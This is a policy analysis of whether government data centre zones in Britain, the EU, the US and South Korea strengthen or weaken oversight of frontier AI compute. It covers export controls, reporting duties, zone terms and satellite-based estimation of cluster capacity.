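# Do fast-tracked data centre zones make frontier compute easier or harder to govern?

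## What is a data centre zone, and what does it mean to govern frontier compute?

A data centre zone is an area where a government offers companies faster permits or other privileges for building data centres, such as an early connection to the electricity grid, a lease on public land or a tax break. Governments have turned to these zones because artificial intelligence runs in very large buildings full of specialised chips, and getting permission to build one can take years. *Special Compute Zones*, a proposal from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, cites a European Commission figure of 48 months or more for the permits and environmental approvals that a data centre in Europe often needs. In the United States, the AI company xAI reportedly had its Colossus data centre running in about four months, partly because it moved into an abandoned factory that already had most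 of its permits.

People who want governments to oversee AI are also interested in these buildings because they house frontier compute, the large clusters of AI chips that companies use to train and run the most capable models. Compute is one of the few ingredients of advanced AI that officials can count and suppliers can withhold. Compute governance means using control over chips, or knowledge about chips and data centres, to oversee AI. A policy that speeds up construction may therefore also change how much a state can see and direct once the machines are running, but it is not obvious whether it would increase or reduce this.

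A data centre zone could make frontier compute easier to govern, because it draws chips into a few known places and the company building there wants something the government can refuse. In exchange, the government can ask for regular reports on who uses the machines, for example. But many governments want the investment, so a region that insists on such reports may lose the campus to a neighbour that doesn't. Both outcomes are plausible, and each may occur in different zones. When comparing them, it helps to distinguish governing the building (land, power, water) from governing the computing done in it, because a government can regulate the building strictly and still have no say over the computing.

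### Why compute is a usable lever

Developers make an AI model out of data, algorithms and computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out what has become the standard case for governing computing power. It starts with the amount of computing power behind notable models, which doubled roughly every six months in the years after 2010 and grew 350-million-fold over 13 years. The price of a given amount of computing halved only every two years or a little longer, so developers kept up the pace mainly by buying more chips and connecting them in bigger clusters.

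Clusters of that size are detectable. Sastry and colleagues note that 20,000 Nvidia H100s, leading AI chips at the time, draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. The halls that house them can cover several football fields, and getting permits and power for them is complicated. Only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. Expected sizes have since grown. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) thought that by 2030 a single frontier training run might need 5 gigawatts, about the demand of a city of a million people.

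Compute is also excludable, meaning its holder can keep others out. Anyone who wants to use a chip must either possess it or rent time on it, and whoever possesses it can cut off renters. Data and algorithms are harder to restrict because they can be copied almost for free once released. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed.

Compute is also fairly easy to quantify, although people often confuse two quantities. A cluster has a rate, the number of operations it can perform per second. A training run has a total, measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, used both. It required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and owners to report the location and computing power of clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations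 per second. A cluster exactly at the second threshold would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, at full theoretical speed to train a model exactly at the first. Real clusters run well below theoretical speed, so they would take longer. An inspector could check a cluster's rate by counting its chips, but not a training run's total, which depends on what the operator ran and for how long.

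The last property is that very few companies make the hardware. The Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Belfield compares this with nuclear technology. Each good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three.

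Even with all of this, a government would not fully know what a data centre does. Sastry and colleagues say that finding a data centre does not identify the models inside it. Large operators mostly rent their machines to customers, and most data centres also run a lot of non-AI work. To find out how customers use the machines, a government would need owners to monitor and report it, which raises privacy concerns. Belfield adds that the whole approach becomes much less useful if developers learn to spread training across many sites, or if better algorithms sharply cut the computing they need.

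### What a government can do with the lever

Sastry and colleagues sort the ways compute can help govern AI into three capacities: visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility, the most basic, means knowing who is developing and running advanced AI, and on what scale. Reporting rules for large clusters and training runs help with this, as would an international registry of chips. Allocation means steering who gets compute and for what, as the United States and Britain do when they fund computing for academics who could not otherwise afford it. Enforcement means ensuring that people follow the rules. A state might deny chips to a company that breaks safety rules, or require hardware that limits how many chips an operator can link together. Some of these ideas are already in pilots, while others still need fundamental research.

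A data centre zone is a way of allocating compute, since it steers where compute goes and who gets it first. Whether it also gives the state knowledge of the computing or power to stop it depends on the zone's terms.

Making compute easier to govern is not always good. Sastry and colleagues list threats to personal privacy, leaks of commercially or strategically sensitive information, and a dangerous centralisation of power among the risks of governing AI through compute. A zone could make oversight easier for a government that its citizens have good reason to distrust.

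### Four points where law can attach

Rules on frontier compute can apply to the building, the chips, the customers who rent computing, or the developers who make the models. Different authorities usually administer each set of rules, and they look for different information.

The building is the oldest and most familiar of these points. Planning authorities decide whether a developer may build a data centre on a given site, and grid companies decide when it gets power. Their concerns are mostly physical. *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for the British parliament, covers planning, energy, water and resilience, with a section on the country's AI Growth Zones. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) has headings on electricity bills, local communities, the environment, jobs and national security. Of these headings, only national security obviously raises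 questions about the computing itself.

Governments control chips mainly through export licences, which give permission to ship a controlled item to a named place or user. The United States matters most because so many AI chips depend on American technology. Its newest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk that chips will end up with someone else. The requirement does not apply to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States if the exporter meets certain reporting duties. The rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that the government never enforced.

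The November rule also requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a significant volume of computing to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An H100 performs nearly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is just under 16,000, and about 760 H100s reach the threshold.

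Two features of this control matter for zones. First, if a data centre takes on such customers after the chips have arrived, its owner or operator must get a licence then, so the obligation lasts as long as the hardware is in use. Second, the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. This exemption depends on the workload, the job the computer is doing, so operators have to know something about that job.

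To comply, data centres must investigate their customers' identity and ownership. This is a form of the know-your-customer check that banks have performed for years. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) considers such checks straightforward for a single provider but much harder across several, because a customer whom one company rejects can split the work among others. The Bureau's rule partly addresses this by counting the combined capacity of linked data centres that work as a unified whole, but that does not obviously help when the providers are unconnected.

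Law can also apply to the model's developer, wherever its computers are. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained on more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents (Ansari, April 2026). California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) takes a lighter approach. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies gain powers to verify their claims. California passed the law in 2025 and is still settling how to apply it, including which companies it should cover and how much detail they must give. New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three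 states' laws under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

These developer rules depend heavily on what companies choose to report. Ansari finds that none of the EU, the United States and Britain has set up an independent technical means of checking reported training compute. Executive Order 14110 came closest to linking data centre oversight with compute oversight, by requiring companies to report the location and computing power of large clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari takes the order as proof that governments can administer such reporting, though nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if a company wanted to cheat.

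### One campus, with and without a zone

Suppose a company wants to build a 200-megawatt campus on the site of a closed coal plant in Spain. The campus could power roughly 100,000 H100 chips, based on the power consumption that Sastry and colleagues give for H100 systems and leaving a generous share for cooling and networking. The company plans to rent most of the chips to an AI developer, which will use well over 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model, and the rest to any paying customer.

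Under ordinary rules, the company applies separately for land use, environmental approval, construction and a grid connection, and waits perhaps four years. If Spain had designated the site as a zone on the model that the Centre for Future Generations proposes, officials would already have carried out the environmental assessment for the whole area. The company would make one application through one portal and show that it meets published standards, which might cover noise at the boundary, water efficiency and the source of its electricity. If the authorities did not object within 180 days, construction could begin.

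The zone has changed a great deal about the building, but not the rules that apply to its chips or customers. The American licence depends on the country of destination and the customers served, and Spain is not on the list of risky destinations in either case. If the operator rented 800 of its chips, less than one per cent of the campus, to a Chinese company, it would cross the American threshold with or without the zone. The developer also has the same duties under the AI Act whether the model comes from this campus or from one that spent four years in the planning system.

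So a fast track does not in itself mean less oversight of AI, but it can weaken oversight in two ways. Faster construction leaves the authorities at the other three points less time to prepare, and a customer-checking regime that a government expected to finish in four years may not exist in six months. Automatic approval also removes one of the few occasions when the company needs the state's consent, so the government loses a chance to bargain unless it has already written its requirements into the standards.

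The Centre's proposal shows that a government can attach conditions to a planning privilege that go beyond the building itself. It includes three tiers of security, and a data centre where a developer trains large foundation models would have to meet the middle tier, with penetration testing and stricter internal access controls. That duty depends on the workload. The proposal comes from an advocate of zones and has no legal force.

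### Four kinds of zone

The Spanish example is a planning fast track, but governments also use the word "zone" for arrangements that work differently. In a planning fast track, the company usually owns or rents its site privately. The government's main leverage is the permit, which loses much of its value to the company once the data centre is built.

A government that leases out its own land is a landlord as well as a regulator. It can put terms into the lease that planning law would not allow, including inspection rights or limits on subletting, and enforce them as a party to the contract. A lease also lasts for decades and may come up for renewal, so the government keeps some leverage after construction. This kind of zone seems the most promising for oversight, at least in principle, but that depends on officials considering the computing when they draft the lease.

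In tax and customs zones, companies pay less tax or import equipment without the usual duties. Free trade zones let firms store, process or move on goods under reduced customs control. This affects chip oversight directly, because customs officers are among the few officials who might notice processors arriving or leaving. Waiving customs controls could weaken oversight of the computing even if every planning rule stayed in place. However, a government can grant a tax break year by year, which gives it a benefit it can withdraw.

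The most far-reaching kind of zone has its own regulator, commercial law or courts. Dubai's international financial centre is an example from another industry. Depending on its charter, such a zone could set its own rules for buildings, customers and developers alike, and these could be stricter or looser than the rest of the country's. The zone could not waive American export law, which applies to the chips wherever they are.

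Real programmes mix these types, and a single campus might have a fast permit, a public lease and a tax exemption. Each privilege can be assessed by asking which of the four legal points it affects and what leverage the government keeps after granting it.

### Two hypotheses, and how to tell them apart

A sensible way to judge whether a zone makes compute easier to govern is to compare a campus in the zone with the same campus under the country's ordinary rules. Compute in the zone is easier to govern if public authorities know more about the capacity, customers and large training runs there, or can more easily steer or stop them. It is harder to govern if they know less or can do less. Faster construction and stricter water rules don't count either way.

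The first hypothesis is that zones make frontier compute easier to govern, because they concentrate it and give governments something to trade for oversight. Belfield similarly argues that because state-of-the-art chips are scarce, a government could let only companies that accept oversight accumulate them in large numbers. The rival hypothesis is that zones make compute harder to govern, because governments compete for the same few investors and lower their demands in turn, a pattern economists and political scientists call a race to the bottom. The two hypotheses lead to different expectations about things outsiders can, in principle, observe.

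| Where to look | If zones make compute easier to govern | If zones make compute harder to govern |
|---|---|---|
| Permits, leases and tax agreements | They contain duties about computing that ordinary permits lack | They contain no such duties, or they remove ones that apply elsewhere |
| Terms over time | Governments keep or tighten them as more zones open | Governments relax them when rivals offer more or investors threaten to leave |
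| What officials know | More about capacity and customers inside the zone than outside it | Less, because the zone has its own exemptions or a weaker inspectorate |
| Response to breaches | Authorities withhold power, expansion or renewal | Authorities overlook breaches to protect the investment |
| Where companies build | Large developers accept zones with oversight terms | Large developers pick the zones that ask least |

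Written terms are the easiest of these signs to find and the easiest to overinterpret, since a duty to report means little if nobody reads the reports. A government that withheld something valuable from a large operator would be much stronger evidence for the first hypothesis. The best evidence for the second would be a government that dropped an oversight term after an investor objected to it. Finding few conditions would not be enough, because the government may never have considered asking for more.

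Both hypotheses could also be wrong. If zones speed up construction without changing the chips, customers or developers, as in the simple version of the Spanish campus, they make little difference to compute governance. Concentrating data centres might still help a little by giving inspectors fewer places to visit, but only if a law requires inspections.

Much depends on whether land, power and time give a government as much bargaining power as chips do. Belfield's proposal gets its leverage from the scarcity of chips, which only a handful of companies make and the United States can license. A government offering a zone usually controls a site with a grid connection but no chips, and how much it can ask in return depends on how many other sites the company could use.

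## What do today's zones waive, and what do they ask in return?

Governments with zone programmes mainly offer data centres quicker permission to build and quicker access to electricity. In return, they mostly ask for efficient use of energy and water and some benefit for people nearby. Britain has designated five zones. The European Union has a detailed proposal but no law yet, while the United States speeds up individual projects and offers federal land. South Korea's data centre act, which provides for special zones, takes effect on 10 March 2027.

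Very few of the terms concern the computing. The main exception is a security test that the British government published in October 2026, which is worded so loosely that it could require a lot or very little.

### What Britain offers

Britain's zones, called AI Growth Zones, are in Culham in Oxfordshire, Blyth and Cobalt Park in north-east England, Anglesey and Trawsfynydd in north Wales, Bridgend in south Wales, and Lanarkshire in Scotland. A site has to show it can support at least 500 megawatts of AI infrastructure. That is a high bar, because all the data centres in the country have a combined capacity of about 2 gigawatts, according to Clark and colleagues.

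The fullest account of the offer is *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025), a policy paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The department considered the wait for a grid connection the biggest obstacle and planned two ways for zones to bypass the queue. Zones would get priority for capacity released when other projects dropped out, and officials could have capacity reserved for a zone at a particular connection point. The department was also exploring whether developers could build their own high-voltage lines and substations. It estimated that the whole package could bring power to a site up to five years sooner.

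Some zones will also get cheaper electricity. Scottish wind farms sometimes generate more power than the grid can carry south, which raises the cost of running the system. Data centres nearby can use the surplus, and from April 2027 the government plans to pass on the savings as a discount of up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in the North East. DSIT put the benefit to a 500-megawatt data centre at up to £80 million a year. A data centre that size running at full power all year would save about £105 million at the Scottish rate, so DSIT's figure implies an average load of roughly three quarters of capacity.

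DSIT planned to review the discount in 2030. It linked the discount to a data centre's location and how much it saves the grid, and set no conditions on how the operator uses its machines.

The zones get less help from the planning system than their name might suggest. DSIT expected most AI data centres to still go through the ordinary local planning process. It offered councils a £4.5 million team of specialists to help assess applications, and said it would protect land for later expansion where appropriate. It also planned to ensure ministers were told about relevant applications, so they could take over a council's decision if necessary. The department called these measures "the floor, rather than the ceiling" of its ambitions.

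The bigger planning changes apply well beyond the zones. Councils in England must now give substantial weight to the national need for data centres. Developers can also choose a national route, designed for projects such as power plants and railways, in which a minister decides instead of the council. They no longer have to consult before applying, as Tom's Hardware's *UK gives data centers option to apply for national importance status* describes. The law behind this change also limits legal challenges, according to The Developer's *Government scraps public consultation on data centres and major infrastructure projects*. Because a campus outside a zone can also use the national route, the main advantage of being inside one is electricity.

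DSIT asked operators for very little in its paper. Public money funds most of the local benefits, including up to £5 million per zone to help local organisations adopt AI. For 25 years, councils in England will keep all the growth in business rates (a tax on commercial property) from their zones. DSIT expected this to bring in roughly £5 million to £10 million a year for each completed site. The paper's plans for power, prices, planning and local benefits include no duty about chips, customers or the security of AI models.

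### What the Data Centre Covenant adds

DSIT published that paper under Keir Starmer's government, which left office in 2026. The present government has kept the five zones and added the Data Centre Covenant, which it announced alongside the Budget on 28 October (Woollacott, 2026, *Data Centre Covenant*). The Covenant is voluntary, but data centres must meet its five tests if they want the government to treat them as "strategic" and help them get a grid connection.

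Four of the tests are about the building and its surroundings. Operators should pay any energy costs they create so that households don't have to, and strategic developers must agree an investment plan with the local community. New facilities should have a Power Usage Effectiveness of 1.3 or better, which means that cooling and other overheads use no more than 0.3 units of energy for every unit that reaches the computers. Strategic sites should also report each year on their energy and water use, emissions and reuse of waste heat. The fourth test covers jobs and British suppliers, and as part of it HM Treasury wants developers to make a "meaningful contribution" to British AI hardware.

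The fifth test, on security, comes closest to the computing. According to a blog summary, Bot Mutiny's *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026), data centres should:

- give the National Health Service and other public services secure and reliable access to compute;
- work with technical authorities such as the National Cyber Security Centre;
- share relevant information with the government;
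- take part in exercises on prioritising essential services.

In exchange, strategic sites can receive reserved or reallocated grid capacity, and the government will help transfer existing connection contracts to them. Projects it considers "exceptionally strategic" may also generate their own power while they wait for a connection. A new Ministerial Control Centre, chaired by the Minister for AI, will oversee the work.

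The government has not yet defined "strategic data centre", so nobody can tell how many operators will have to pass the tests, or whether a site in a Growth Zone will qualify automatically. Bot Mutiny found no penalty for failing a test. The obvious sanction is to refuse help with the grid. The Covenant is still a real change from the 2025 paper, because the government now asks for something in return for its help.

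### What the British zones have delivered

Designation has not visibly sped up planning so far. Data Centre Review's *AI Growth Zones yet to accelerate planning activity, FOI data suggests* reports an analysis by Search Acumen, a property data firm, of planning figures released under freedom of information law. The district of South Oxfordshire, where Culham became the first zone in January 2025, granted eight relevant permissions in 2023, five in 2024 and one in 2025. North Tyneside's total rose from four to ten in 2025, but many of those projects were under way before the area became part of a zone that September.

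These figures are weaker evidence than they may look, because they count permissions without measuring how long each took, and they cover whole council areas. A single permission for a huge campus would also matter more than eight for small extensions. The timing limits them too. DSIT only published its package in November 2025, planned to launch its delivery unit the following January, and won't start the electricity discounts until April 2027. Search Acumen's data are therefore mostly a test of whether the label alone attracted projects. The label apparently had little effect, and many of the AI-related schemes that had come forward in the zones were minor or still awaiting a decision.

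Nebius, a company that rents out AI computing, has agreed to install equipment at Vantage Data Centers' campus in Newport. Data Centre Review describes this as the first announced commitment of its kind in the South Wales zone. In the North East, a £10 billion campus planned at Blyth could eventually contain ten data centres. But construction lags well behind site announcements, and officials have had few chances to show how they would treat a large AI operator in a zone.

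### The European Union's acceleration zones

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on 3 June, would make zones compulsory in much of Europe. Any member state where companies are adding data centre capacity would have to designate at least one "data centre acceleration zone" within six months of the law taking effect. The Commission wants to triple the EU's capacity in five to seven years and spread it more evenly between countries.

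The proposal sets no minimum size in megawatts. When choosing a site, governments would have to consider the smallest and largest facilities it could hold, the available grid capacity and network connections, and whether anyone nearby could use the waste heat. They should prefer previously developed land and look for ways to limit environmental damage. Where appropriate, they would analyse the zones' energy needs at least every three years and make sure grid companies took the results into account.

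The biggest time saving comes from doing much of the permitting before a developer arrives. The government would carry out the environmental assessments and planning procedures for the whole zone, then issue a single "aggregated baseline permit". A company would need further permits only for what this left out, such as matters specific to its installation or its grid connection. Authorities would have to decide within 12 months of receiving a complete application, and a single information point would help the company deal with them. Article 13 sets this deadline but does not itself grant automatic approval if an authority misses it.

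Article 11 covers conditions within the zones. If a government sets sustainability requirements, it must use the EU's standard indicators for data centres. Governments must also make sure that resources in the zone are allocated on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, and stop companies from reserving them speculatively. The article does not directly require data centre operators to do anything, although national rules made under it presumably would.

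The fairness rule could affect how a government adds oversight of computing. Requiring every large AI cluster in the zone to report its capacity would probably be acceptable because it would treat similar companies alike, but a special demand on one foreign developer would be harder to defend. Officials would issue the baseline permit before knowing who would build there, so in any case they would have to write general requirements early or put them in a later permit for the specific installation.

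Other parts of the Act deal with computing, but they apply regardless of zones. Article 14 lets the Commission designate "strategic projects" that meet at least two of five criteria, which include supporting public services, helping the electricity grid and using European chips. The status is meant to last for the project's predicted lifetime, but the Commission can withdraw it if the project stops qualifying. Withdrawal can therefore serve as a sanction after construction, though the criteria do not include safety testing or knowing who the customers are.

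Under Article 15, the Commission would also monitor how much compute is available in the EU to find regions with too little capacity. The article does not require operators to report who uses their chips, but the regional data could still help a regulator decide where to look for large clusters.

The Act sets much stricter rules for cloud services sold to public bodies. It defines four assurance levels, and providers seeking any of the upper three must pay for an independent audit and give the auditors access to relevant data and premises. National authorities could inspect premises, demand information and impose fines. But the Commission tied these rules to selling to the public sector, not to building in a zone, so a private AI developer could train a model in an acceleration zone without being subject to any of them.

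The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act is not yet law. Members of the European Parliament presented a report on the proposal on 11 November, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). A week later, European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still listed it as legislation in progress. Several European stakeholders support the Act, while others, mostly from outside the EU, worry about losing market access and consider it discriminatory. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, still have to agree on a text. Even if the Act took effect in mid-2027, governments would have until the end of that year to designate their zones, and a company applying then could wait until late 2028 for its permit.

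### The United States and South Korea

President Trump's Executive Order 14318, from July 2025, gives privileges to projects rather than areas. It covers data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, and related infrastructure such as power lines. A project can qualify through its electrical load, a commitment of at least $500 million, its importance to national security, or selection by certain cabinet secretaries. Federal agencies must look for ways to exempt qualifying projects from full environmental review, and must simplify several permits under pollution, water and wildlife law. The federal permitting council can publish a project's timetable and track whether agencies keep to it.

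The order sets no conditions on chips, customers or model security in return. It also revoked Executive Order 14141, President Biden's plan for data centres on federal land, which had included security terms for developers. The new order's reach is limited because states and local governments make most planning decisions in America, and a developer building on private land may need little from the federal government.

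Federal land is closer to a true zone. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites, all with a history of nuclear work, for AI data centres and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. The department planned to bring in private developers and hoped data centres would be running by the end of 2027. As landlord, it could also include duties about computing in each lease.

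Congress has since changed the rules nationwide. The White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026) announced the signing on 3 December and presented the law as a way to speed up permits and lower costs. According to the Associated Press' *Trump signs permitting reform bill targeting energy costs and project delays* (2026), the law aims to speed up energy projects and make new AI data centres cover the electricity costs they add. Geman's *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill* (2026) reports that the bill deeply divided Democrats and also split climate groups. The electricity cost condition resembles the first test in Britain's Covenant, and both concern the building.

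South Korea's special zones have no track record yet because the data centre act that provides for them is not in force. A separate law, the AI Basic Act, has regulated AI developers there since January 2026.

### The programmes side by side

The table covers zones and the closely related schemes that speed up individual projects. A dash means that the detail is unconfirmed.

| Programme | Size threshold | Steps shortened or skipped | Duties in return | Who receives information | Built so far |
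|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Growth Zones | Site able to support 500 MW | Priority for grid capacity; help with planning; cheaper power in some regions | Few for operators in the 2025 paper | DSIT's delivery unit | Five zones designated; first capacity deal in South Wales; little planning activity at Culham |
| UK Data Centre Covenant | "Strategic" sites, not yet defined | Reserved or transferred grid connections; temporary on-site power in rare cases | Energy costs, local investment, environment, jobs, security | Government; the public for energy and water reports | Too new to judge |
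| EU acceleration zones (proposed) | None | Baseline permit for the whole zone; 12-month limit | National sustainability rules using EU indicators; fair allocation | National information points, on permits; Commission, on total capacity | Nothing, as the Act is not yet law |
| US Executive Order 14318 | More than 100 MW of new load for AI | Some environmental reviews; simpler federal permits | None on computing | Federal permitting council, on timetables | Applies to projects, so it has no zones of its own |
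| US Department of Energy sites | Varies by site | Access to federal land | Set in each lease | Department of Energy, as landlord | Four sites chosen in 2025; operation planned by the end of 2027 |
| US permitting law of December 2026 | — | Permits for energy projects | New AI data centres cover added electricity costs | — | Signed on 3 December 2026 |
| South Korea's special zones | — | — | — | — | Nothing, as the act starts on 10 March 2027 |

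### Do any of the duties concern the computing?

Two programmes mention chips, but for reasons of industrial policy. The Covenant encourages the use of British AI hardware, and the European Commission would count European processors in a project's favour when choosing strategic projects. Neither would require a data centre to tell officials how many chips it holds or who its customers are, and neither would stop it from acquiring more chips.

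Energy reporting may reveal more about the chips than either hardware clause. Suppose a British campus reports that it used 1,000 gigawatt-hours of electricity in a year and has a Power Usage Effectiveness of 1.3. About 770 gigawatt-hours went to the computers, an average of 88 megawatts. At the consumption Sastry and colleagues give for H100 systems, that would run roughly 70,000 H100s constantly. The true number could be quite different if the chips were newer or often idle, or if much of the hardware was not for AI. An official could still tell a frontier-sized cluster from an ordinary server hall, but not whether it had been used to train a new model or to answer users' questions.

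The Covenant asks data centres to serve the NHS and other public bodies and to practise prioritising essential services. These exercises do not give the government legal power to move compute from one customer to another in an emergency. Such a power would give it some of the control over allocation that advocates of compute governance want. The exercises are meant to keep hospitals running rather than to restrict a dangerous AI project, and the Covenant does not require operators to check who their other customers are.

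Working with the National Cyber Security Centre could help protect AI models from theft, depending on what the centre asks for. It might concentrate instead on keeping services online, the more traditional concern with critical infrastructure. Officials could also interpret the promise to share relevant information broadly, to cover large training runs and the identity of major customers, or narrowly, to cover only power cuts and cyberattacks. If they want the broader version, the definition of a strategic data centre would be a good place to include it, because the government has said it will publish additional criteria at the same time.

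No published term in the British or proposed European zones requires an operator to test a model for dangerous abilities or report a training run. As in the Spanish example, the privileges don't change export controls or AI law. A campus inside one of these zones therefore faces much the same rules on computing as one outside, though the British security test may add to them.

### How much frontier compute is in the zones?

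Probably less than one per cent of the world's frontier compute now runs in zones under the British, US, EU and South Korean programmes. This is a rough estimate, because no official body publishes the figure. The EU and South Korea contribute nothing yet, because their zones do not legally exist. The US Department of Energy did not expect its sites to be fully under way before the end of 2027. That leaves Britain, where the zones include some existing data centres but developers have only begun to commit large amounts of AI capacity.

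In 2023, the roughly 140 data centres above 100 megawatts had a combined capacity of at least 14 gigawatts, so a finished 500-megawatt zone would have equalled less than 4 per cent of their total. That figure understates the zone's importance for AI, because many of those data centres did little AI work. But companies have built a great deal of AI capacity since then, mostly in the United States and mostly on private land.

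The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a zone. In Texas, for example, local governments must designate a "reinvestment zone" before they grant certain property tax abatements, and the large campus OpenAI uses in Abilene received a local abatement. If every such tax area counted, a sizeable part of America's frontier compute might already be in zones. Including the eight national computing hubs towards which China's government has steered data centres since 2022 would raise the total, as would including planned campuses in the Gulf. Under the broadest definition, the share could be a large minority or even more, though many of these places offer only a tax break and no special permitting.

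If each of Britain's five zones reached the 500-megawatt minimum by 2030, together they would have at least 2.5 gigawatts, about 42 per cent of the 6 gigawatts of AI capacity that the government thinks the country will need. That assumes companies build the capacity planned for each site, and the planning figures from Culham give little reason to expect this to happen on schedule.

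## Does gathering compute in a few places make it easier to see?

Gathering compute in a few places makes it easier to find and measure, but analysts already do much of this without zones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, has mapped 99 large AI data centres in a database. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the database covered about 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in early December 2026, though the true share could plausibly be from 30 to 79 per cent. Outsiders find it much harder to learn who uses the machines and for what, and a zone will help with that only if its terms require somebody to report it.

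### What an outsider can learn

Companies have to tell local authorities a lot before they build. An American data centre normally needs an air quality permit, because its backup generators burn diesel. The permit documents give the number and size of the generators. Companies often install enough to run the whole site at peak load, so an analyst can use these figures to make a first estimate of the site's power. This method is becoming less reliable, because many of the largest AI sites now have too little backup to cover peak load. Applications may also contain blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name.

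Grid operators sometimes publish similar information. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, reported new electricity loads in 2024 that included many large data centres. Tax agreements can also help. Epoch AI used one to study a campus that the developer Crusoe is building.

Permits and grid filings describe plans, which often change, but satellite images show what a company has built. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are sharp enough to show cleared land and new roofs, while the best commercial images show individual fans. Cooling equipment outside the building, rows of generators and a nearby substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. When Epoch AI's researchers read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land. They confirmed what they found by comparing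 the buildings with those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

Chip deliveries provide a separate check. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman) describes a dataset of total shipments by the main chip designers, and customs records help show which countries the chips went to. Neither source identifies the building where the chips are installed. Customs records can also disagree. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

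### From cooling fans to chips

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so a data centre's cooling equipment gives a good idea of how much power its computers can draw. Epoch AI built a statistical model from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model estimates how much heat a unit can remove from visible features, such as the number of fans and their diameter. The calculation then has three steps:

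- Multiply the capacity of each unit by the number of units, and divide by an allowance for heat from lights and power supplies. This gives the IT power, meaning the power available to the computers.
- Multiply the IT power by 1.2 for large cloud companies, or 1.4 for others, to get the power of the whole site including cooling.
- Divide the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network, to get the number of chips.

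The last step requires knowing the type of chip. If the owner hasn't disclosed it, Epoch AI infers it from what the company was buying about three months before the building opened. It then expresses the total in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same theoretical speed.

At a Google data centre in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers on one building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The cooling water flow listed in a permit implies almost exactly the same capacity. Six sources gave estimates between 139 and 190 megawatts for each building at OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

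The method can also produce large errors. Epoch AI once mistook the condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. It now thinks 80 per cent of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Other analysts don't always agree with Epoch AI. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells companies its own satellite-based model, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Data Center Richness's *Data Centers 2026* compared the two and found that Epoch AI expected Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, to be the first to reach a gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

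### How much computing can 500 megawatts do?

A 500-megawatt site, the minimum for a British AI Growth Zone, could power about 357,000 H100s, since each needs about 1.4 kilowatts including its server, network and cooling. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers, but chips spend much of a training run waiting for data. If they achieve 40 per cent of that speed, the whole site performs about 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations per second and reaches 10²⁶ FLOP in about eight days.

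That was the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110. The site would pass the EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ in under 20 hours.

Newer chips shorten these times. xAI has installed a later Nvidia chip, the GB200, at its Colossus 2 data centre. Epoch AI's database of computing clusters implies that each GB200 processor needs about 2.4 kilowatts and can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. The same site would hold only 208,000 of them but perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about five and a half days. Most frontier training now probably uses 8-bit numbers, which both chips handle about twice as fast, so the real times could be half as long.

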